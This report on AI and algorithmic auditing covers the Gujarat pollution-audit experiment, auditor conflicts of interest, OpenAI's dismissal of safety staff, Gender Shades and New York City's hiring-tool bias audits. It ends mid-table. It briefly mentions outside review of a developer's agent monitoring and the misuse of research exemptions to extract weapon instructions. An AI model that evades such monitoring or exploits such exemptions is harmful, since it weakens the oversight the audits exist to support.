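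- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

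Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old scheme, whose auditors had not been warned. These approximate shares follow from the study's estimates:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-check | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29% | 5% |

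The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. For airborne particles, auditors under the old scheme put 73% of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the re-checks found only 19% there. Under the new scheme, auditors still put 39% of readings in that range, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

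In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both schemes at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the client was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers commissioned their own survey and found that these plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, mostly because they put less pollution into the water. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases.

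The emissions result is less certain than the false-reporting result because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

### Why nobody knows which change mattered

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The changes probably depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still invented the readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still have won clients. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, they would not have had enough money to take the samples.

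The evidence on individual parts of the scheme is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new scheme, with no such jump under the old one. Auditors who had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old scheme, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Both findings suggest that accuracy pay and re-checks helped, but neither comes from a randomised comparison. The experiment does not show that a government could cut false reports by 80% by copying only the random assignment of auditors.

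### What would carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The finding about incentives seems most likely to carry over, since the same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired, paid and checked them. There is no obvious reason AI auditors would be unaffected by such incentives.

Re-checking AI audits would be harder than re-checking pollution audits in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. A second AI auditor could rerun a fixed set of tests on the same version of a model, or re-examine a log of safety incidents. But if two auditors disagree about whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, the disagreement does not show that either was biased.

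Random re-checks are also less likely to catch a dishonest AI auditor, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, and each had an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one was re-checked was 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If an AI auditor with two clients softened both reports, the chance at the same rate would be only 36%. The re-checkers would have to look at nearly every audit, which is probably feasible with so few developers.

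Random assignment would be less effective in a small market. With five developers and four auditors, everyone would soon know which auditors were strict, and each auditor would keep auditing the same companies. The pool would stop a developer from withholding the fee, but the developer could still delay handing over documents or offer jobs to the auditor's best people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it surely does at a frontier developer.

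Gujarat's plants had to submit audits to a regulator that could shut them down, so more honest reports gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up. A company that does badly in a voluntary AI audit rarely faces serious consequences.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on financial interests | Auditors who profit when the auditee does well | Excludes firms and experts with existing ties |
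| Waiting period between jobs | Auditors who try to please a future employer | Discourages scarce experts from auditing |
| Rotation | Relationships that become too comfortable | Each new auditor has to learn the company afresh |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The regulator may choose badly, or for political reasons |
| Pooled levy | Companies that use the fee as leverage | Somebody has to set fees and decide who gets how much auditing |
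| Philanthropic funding | Dependence on developers' money | Uncertain income, and donors with interests of their own |
| Liability for negligent audits | Careless or overly kind reports | Auditors promise less, and small ones may leave |

The September 2026 White House accord requires none of these remedies. Desai points out that it calls for independent assessments but includes no definition of independence or rules for handling conflicts of interest. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start work. Disclosure would take little effort, but readers who learned of a conflict would still have to guess how much it affected the report.

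Bans and waiting periods can exclude needed expertise because so many of the relevant experts have worked both for AI companies and for the organizations that assess them. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI, where she had been an intern. A waiting period would have delayed both moves. It might also deter people from becoming auditors, because they would have to wait a year or two after leaving before they could take a much better-paid job. A narrow rule that only kept people from auditing a company they had recently left, or joining one they had recently audited, would lose far less expertise than a ban on anyone with ties to the industry.

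Mandatory auditor rotation does not reliably prevent lenient audits. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with each plant, and they still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. An auditor who has to leave one client can use a reputation for leniency to attract the next. The European Union requires large companies to change their audit firm periodically, normally after ten years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported a similar rule for the United States before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation may encourage care, because another auditor will eventually look at the same company. But a new auditor could spend months learning how a frontier developer works, and there may be only two or three qualified replacements.

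Assignment by a regulator and a pooled levy address the conflict most directly. They work best together, because a company could still pick its auditor under a levy alone and haggle over the fee under assignment alone. The money should not be a serious obstacle. If six developers each needed an annual audit at the second AI Assurance Level, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost at least $1 million, the levy would need to raise at least $6 million a year. The United States already funds the PCAOB through compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. But the Gujarat experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money and the plants in the new scheme got their audits free.

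The harder problem is who would run the scheme. The regulator would need to know which auditors are competent to examine which risks, and a government that wanted a developer to do well, or badly, could choose an auditor likely to give that result. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. In the meantime, they want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot get an easier audit by shopping around. They also want developers, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work, which is the proposal closest to Gujarat's re-checks.

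Philanthropy already supports much of this field. Miles Brundage, who led the paper on frontier AI auditing and spent seven years at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits but doesn't plan to sell them. Kahn reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. The $7.5 million would pay for 12 to 25 audits at the lowest assurance level, by Brundage and colleagues' estimates. That would be enough for a start, but donors could stop giving at any time.

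Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists among AVERI's donors the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain business if audits became common, and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier developers. Five AI companies have also offered AVERI free credits to use their models. No donor provides most of the money. AVERI publishes its donor list, so outsiders can at least judge these ties.

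Liability would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients, but auditors can also protect themselves by saying less. The big accounting firms may have done this when they declined to reach conclusions on platforms under investigation. A small non-profit auditor could not pay for the damage from a serious cyberattack, so the threat of an enormous claim would do little to make it more careful and might drive it out of the field. Losing accreditation after negligent work seems a more proportionate penalty for small auditors.

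For audits required by law, the Gujarat results support assigning auditors, paying them from pooled fees and re-checking their work, as a package. For voluntary audits, which a developer can walk away from, the most practical protection may be the auditor's right to describe the terms publicly. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so Apollo could tell readers if the scope was too narrow, even if it couldn't widen it.

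### When a company's staff talk to assessors

Even an auditor with no financial ties to a developer depends on what the developer's employees are willing to say. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

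Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood.

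The other two cases had less to do with assessors. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

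OpenAI disputes this. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it says a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations.

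Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and an employee could break a real rule while telling an assessor something it needed to know. But the effect on future assessments depends only partly on who is right, because employees who have heard Korbak's account and don't know exactly what he did wrong have good reason to tell assessors as little as possible. The former employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. Mowshowitz reports that METR was one of the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November, so the work did not end. No public evidence connects the limits on the assessors' access to the dismissals.

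Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the company and the assessor agreed in writing, before the work began, what staff could discuss and whom they should ask when in doubt, honest employees would know they were safe and the company could point to a specific breach. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids a company's executives to mislead its auditors. A voluntary AI assessment has no such rule unless the contract includes one.

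### Auditors without an invitation

An uninvited auditor avoids most of these conflicts because the company has no fee or privileged access to withdraw. Outsiders can also find problems that paid auditors miss, as the Financial Times did at Wirecard. But a company that dislikes their work may close their accounts or sue them.

In the United States, researchers long feared the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorised use of computers. Testing a website for discrimination often means creating fake accounts, which breaks the site's terms of use, and it was unclear whether this was also a crime. A federal court in Washington held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that it was not, and the Supreme Court read the law more narrowly the following year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But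 a test for racial bias may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop a company from suing.

Companies have used account bans and lawsuits against outside researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research critical of the company. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but a lawsuit can badly harm a small organisation even if the organisation wins.

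In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support. Such a promise is easy to make, but a developer can withdraw it. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues propose would be harder to withdraw, but it would cover only auditors who follow established good practice. Without that condition, someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. But the condition could also exclude newcomers if established auditors got to define good practice. For the largest online services, the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by giving qualifying researchers a right to public data, and the Commission has enforced this right by fining X.

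For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, collected 152 anonymous survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. They classified auditors partly by who hires them, counting an auditor under contract to the company as a second party and only one with no contract as a third party. By that definition, ORCAA's work for HireVue was not a third-party audit.

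Hardly any respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. Common obstacles included companies' reluctance to undergo audits and the lack of means to enforce the findings. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, a larger role for the people whom AI systems might harm, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly including accreditation. They also recommended compulsory disclosure of key findings for peer review. Auditors would benefit from compulsory audits, so their support for stronger rules is not surprising. The disclosure recommendation is more revealing because it would expose the auditors' own work to criticism.

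## Audit reports and what follows from them

An auditor who finds a flaw usually has no power to make the developer fix it. Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's filter against biological misuse failed for nine days without anyone noticing. Several steps have to follow before the finding leads to a lasting repair or a penalty, and somebody can block or weaken each one.

| Step | What should happen | Who can stop or weaken it |
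|---|---|---|
| Draft | The auditor writes up the failure and shows it to the developer | The auditor, by softening it |
| Response | The developer corrects factual errors | The developer, by stalling or by disputing judgements as if they were facts |
| Opinion | The auditor decides how much the failure matters | The auditor, by calling it immaterial |
| Redaction | The developer asks to remove secrets | The developer, by removing embarrassing details too |
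| Publication | The auditor or the developer releases the report | Whoever holds a veto under the contract, often the developer |
| Repair | Engineers fix the filter and the alarm that should have caught the failure | The developer's managers |
| Re-check | An auditor tests the repair | The developer, by inviting nobody back |
| Sanction | A regulator, court or customer imposes a cost | The regulator or customer, by doing nothing, or a court on appeal |

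The developer needs a chance to respond because outside auditors make mistakes. They might report that the filter failed when only its log did. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct such errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. It can be hard to tell a correction from undue influence. A developer might reply, for example, that a second filter was running, so the word "failure" is misleading. The auditor could check whether the second filter was running and print the objection to the word "failure" as the developer's reply, instead of rewriting the finding.

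Brundage and colleagues accept that the public may get only a summary or a redacted version, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. Readers of the public version can't tell whether details were removed because they were dangerous or because they were embarrassing, unless the auditor is free to tell them, as Transluce is under its terms with OpenAI. The new Illinois law also sets rules on redaction. A company's veto over publication is a more serious problem because outsiders might never hear of a review it blocked. Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of its August 2026 Risk Report, though it let the whole review appear. Where companies hold vetoes, published reviews may be more favorable than the average review.

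Only the developer can fix the problems an audit finds. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them. Even a law that requires audits may not require companies to follow the auditor's advice. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform has a month to answer the auditor's recommendations and may reject them if it gives reasons. X, for example, rejected recommendations on systemic risk from its auditor, FTI.

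A re-check matters because a company's account of its own repair may be too favourable. For instance, METR has not confirmed OpenAI's repairs to its agent monitoring. A re-check also needs new test questions, since a developer could fix the exact cases in the report and leave similar ones alone. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, which would make it harder to fix only the tested cases.

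### Gender Shades and its re-test

The best-documented case in which publicity led to fixes is Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of face-analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The programs guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. Existing collections of test photographs mostly showed light-skinned people, so the researchers made their own. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, the new collection contained the faces of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 46% had darker skin and 45% were women.

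The researchers ran the test in May 2017. In December they sent the paper to the three companies, with the company names left out, and told them when it would become public. The names appeared in the New York Times in February 2018. Security researchers disclose software flaws in much the same way, giving the company time to respond but no power to stop publication.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

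| Company | In first test? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. On the roughly 270 faces of darker-skinned women, Microsoft's program went from about 56 mistakes to four, a change far too large to be due to chance.

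IBM had run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0% in their re-test. IBM had counted only the answers that its program gave with at least 99% confidence.

The comparison between named and unnamed companies is weaker evidence than the named companies' improvement. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini could not measure how fast those two were improving. Both made fewer errors overall in 2018 than IBM and Megvii had in 2017. With only five companies, there was also a one-in-ten chance that the two unnamed ones would rank in the bottom two places even if naming made no difference.

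The design also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of private notice. IBM released its new version two weeks after the New York Times article, which is very little time to collect data and retrain a model. It had probably started work before the article appeared, but it knew that publication was coming.

The companies not named in the first test reacted differently once the re-test named them. Biometric Update reports that, according to the chief executive of Kairos, the company released a new algorithm in October, inspired by the research. Amazon's cloud division called the testing "ill-advised", according to ITPro's *MIT research finds ethnic and gender bias in Amazon Rekognition*. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2019) objected that press headlines went beyond the evidence, because the tested software guessed a person's gender and did not identify anyone.

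ITIF was right about the distinction, but later tests found disparities in face recognition too. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined 189 algorithms, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. Better gender classification had evidently not solved the wider problem. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits, which suggests that companies mostly fix the problems auditors measure.

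Fixing a problem can also cause new harm. To make its programs more accurate, IBM built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Gender Shades had given campaigners evidence, but these decisions followed mass protests against racism, so the audit only partly explains them.

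### Which audits lead to accountability

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 with work by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. Their definition of an audit covers any independent assessment meant to hold someone to account, including newspaper investigations. Only some of this work achieved its aims. Academics often treated an audit as an intellectual exercise and rarely demanded specific changes.

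Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. They also contributed to the end of a liver-allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. Campaigners also had successes, such as the court order the American Civil Liberties Union won against algorithmic cuts to disabled people's benefits in Idaho. The effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear, partly because consultants publish so little.

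In the successful audits, the auditors tended to name a target and ask for something specific. Birhane and colleagues thought this mattered more than whether the auditor worked for the company or whether the audit came before or after release. Gender Shades fits this pattern because it named three competitors and reported an error rate that each could improve.

Their study can't show how often each kind of audit succeeds, because outside academia it covered only a few prominent organisations, including just two newsrooms, and successful investigations are easier to find than ones that nobody noticed. It would also miss repairs that a company made quietly after a confidential audit. The advice to be specific is still plausible, because a company can ignore a general complaint more easily than a specific one. CDT (2025) similarly argues that assessing a system against a defined standard can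 be highly compelling, for example by triggering required repairs or deciding whether a product may enter a market.

The Center for Democracy and Technology has since set out eight factors that third-party assessment needs in order to be effective, because a policy that sounds like common sense can easily go wrong. Its main example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which it says was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

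### What gives a report force

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that any of the usual levers has changed a frontier developer's conduct.

An uninvited auditor can publicly name companies with few resources and without anyone's permission. Raji and Buolamwini thought naming several competitors at once helped, because none of them wanted to fall behind. This works less well for frontier developers because their safety procedures are hard to compare. In the clearest recent case of a developer acting on outsiders' findings, OpenAI repaired its monitoring. But it received the full findings in a private report, so it might have made the repairs without any publicity.

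A regulator can impose a cost that a company can't ignore. *Can AI be Accountable? (2025)* cites the £12.7 million fine that the UK's Information Commissioner imposed on TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. But regulators do not always rely on auditors. The European Commission, for example, fined X partly over researchers' access to data, even though X's auditor had passed it on that duty. Illinois officials will have no mandatory audit reports to act on until 2028, when the state's audit requirement takes effect.

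Buyers can act faster than regulators because they can refuse a contract without proving that anyone broke the law. AI companies probably hold many of their security certificates because customers asked for them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier AI audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would work only if governments were willing to turn developers away, and they may have few suitable models to choose from.

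Insurers could reward a good audit with a lower premium. Suppose a developer has cover for $100 million, and an audit persuades the insurer that the yearly chance of a full claim is 2% rather than 3%. The insurer's expected yearly payout falls by $1 million, roughly the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. But this incentive is weakest for the worst risks, because the insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above the limit. A disaster that does $50 billion of damage would still cost it only $100 million.

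The market for insuring AI risks has hardly started. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so good audits must exist before insurers can reward them. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly, and to buy from frontier developers only if the developers have explicit cover for AI risks.

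A board can order a fix the day it reads a report, and it can see details left out of the public version. But outsiders rarely learn what the board did. The board committee that will receive Transluce's full report on OpenAI has nothing to act on yet, because Transluce is only starting its work this month.

### Audit-washing

Some critics think a favourable report can do more harm than good through "audit-washing", which *Can AI be Accountable?* defines as powerful interests using audits to "create the impression of accountability, without supporting true accountability". A company might publish a good result on a narrow question and let customers and lawmakers assume that it covers the whole product. The public tends to expect more of audits than auditors promise. CDT similarly warns that badly designed assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

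The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies chose. Government institutes and uninvited researchers also test models, though most assessors with inside access need the developer's consent.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the evaluators themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent work, which Bak-Coleman says "paint independence over" evaluations that industry has captured. As he reads them, the conditions' check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also says the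 conditions cannot stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose future access after a harsh report.

The last point is the hardest to answer, because it applies to any voluntary assessment. But Bak-Coleman illustrates his case with an invented evaluator, and loopholes in a rule do not prove that anyone softened a report. METR, which depends on developers for access, publicly criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed with the report's conclusion, however, so this is only modest evidence that evaluators can resist pressure to soften their reports.

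### When an imperfect audit beats none

Gender Shades was an imperfect audit that covered one task and used 1,270 photographs, and its researchers had no inside access, yet the products improved. The Center for Democracy and Technology says outside assessors could bring fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise than purely internal reviews. Even an auditor who misses most flaws will sometimes find one the developer overlooked.

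Whether an audit makes people safer depends on how they react to a favourable report. Suppose auditors find 40% of a product's dangerous flaws and the developer fixes half of those. If all the flaws are equally harmful and people use the product as before, harm falls by 20%. But if the report leads people to use the product 25% more in risky settings, harm returns to its old level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and any larger increase would leave people worse off than if there had been no audit.

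An imperfect audit is therefore most useful when the auditor states plainly in the report what they did not examine, so that readers don't become complacent. It also helps if the auditor is free to publish bad news, since a company can more easily leave a flaw unfixed when nobody else hears about it. The audit should add to other checks on the company rather than replace them. Some US proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass an outside assessment. Developers would then have less reason to look for flaws themselves, and people harmed by a flaw the assessor missed could lose their claim to compensation.

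## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has made employers who use certain hiring software get a "bias audit" every year and publish the results. The City Council passed the law by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Fortune also reported a critic's view that late changes had weakened the law until it mostly restated federal civil rights law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law relies on publicity. Applicants can use the results to decide where to apply, which should push employers towards fairer tools.

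### Which employers and tools the law covers

The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York City office and to remote jobs attached to one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it and settled most of the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple result, such as a score or a ranking, that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. DCWP reads "substantially" narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

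The law does not apply to an employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to an interview and 20% to references, because the interview counts as much as the score. If the employer moves five percentage points from the interview to the score, it needs an audit, even though the software has not changed.

DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law covers only people who have applied for a specific job. An employer can therefore use software without an audit to search a database of CVs and choose whom to invite to apply. Most employers rent their tools from vendors. A vendor may commission an audit and share it with customers, but the employer remains legally responsible for meeting the audit requirement.

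### What the employer must do

An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The employer must publish a summary in the jobs section of its website, including the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, the source of the data, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

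An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, and if during the audit it is not employed by the employer or vendor and has no significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors. The employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days), but note that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, job advert or applicant.

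### The impact ratio

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 800 women:

- Men's selection rate: 200 / 1,000 = 20%
- Women's selection rate: 120 / 800 = 15%
- Impact ratio for women: 15% / 20% = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidance on hiring, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold. But the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio, and DCWP's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a low ratio could help someone sue.

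The rule's federal standing has weakened since the city adopted its law. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcement against disparate impact (unequal results without proof of intent) contradicts the main federal law on job discrimination.

Some tools score applicants instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 16 men and four women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

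### How the data change the ratio

Auditors may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose the employer in the example above shares an audit with a larger one, where the tool passes 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,600 of 8,000 women. The combined rates are 20% for men and about 19.5% for women, so the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.98, and readers of the audit wouldn't see the disparity at the smaller employer.

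Pooling can also create a disparity that no single employer has:

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 0.43 |

Here the tool passes men and women equally at each employer, but more women applied to the employer that rejects nearly everyone.

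For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools seemed to include results from the same analyses.

Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. Many people decline to state their race or sex, and DCWP forbids auditors to guess it. In 83% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues found, some of this information was missing, and in several of them the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. To show how much this could matter, they calculated the lowest and highest selection rate a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. With *s* people selected out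 of *n* in the group, and *x* unknown applicants, the limits are:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 200 people of unknown sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 120 / 1,000, or 12%. If it passed them all, the rate would be 320 / 1,000, or 32%. With the men's rate held at 20%, the ratio could be from 0.6 to 1.6.

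By this method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. They recommend that auditors also report results for the unknown applicants, which would narrow the range considerably. If the audit in the example showed that the tool had passed 36 of the 200, the ratio would lie between about 0.62 and 0.93.

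The ratio is unstable for small groups. In an example in DCWP's rules, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A small group with the highest selection rate can also distort every other group's ratio. If the tool in the first example also assessed five people in another category and selected two, the top rate would become 40%, and the men's ratio would fall to 0.5.

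An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically reasonable, but it means that Native American and Pacific Islander applicants often have no published ratio, however large the employer. Auditors disagree on whether an excluded group's selection rate can still count as the highest. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, which should be impossible under the city's definition.

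When an employer has too little real data, an auditor may use test data, and DCWP sets no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores measured nothing about the tool.

### What the audit leaves out

The audit doesn't examine validity, which is whether people with high scores do the job better than people with low ones. An employer could therefore publish excellent impact ratios for a useless tool. For example, a tool that picked applicants by tossing a coin would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large group.

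The required audit also doesn't cover disability or age. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case about software that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 would not have needed to test for age bias. Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the groups that the law requires.

The required calculations need only a table of applicants and results, so an auditor can complete them without seeing the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer also does not have to publish ratios for its human recruiters. An applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 might ask for a human reviewer instead and unknowingly get one who is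 more biased.

Some companies have still made strong claims about these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the audit's public version. Critics of audit-washing object to this kind of claim.

### What researchers found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

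| Employers | Number checked | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
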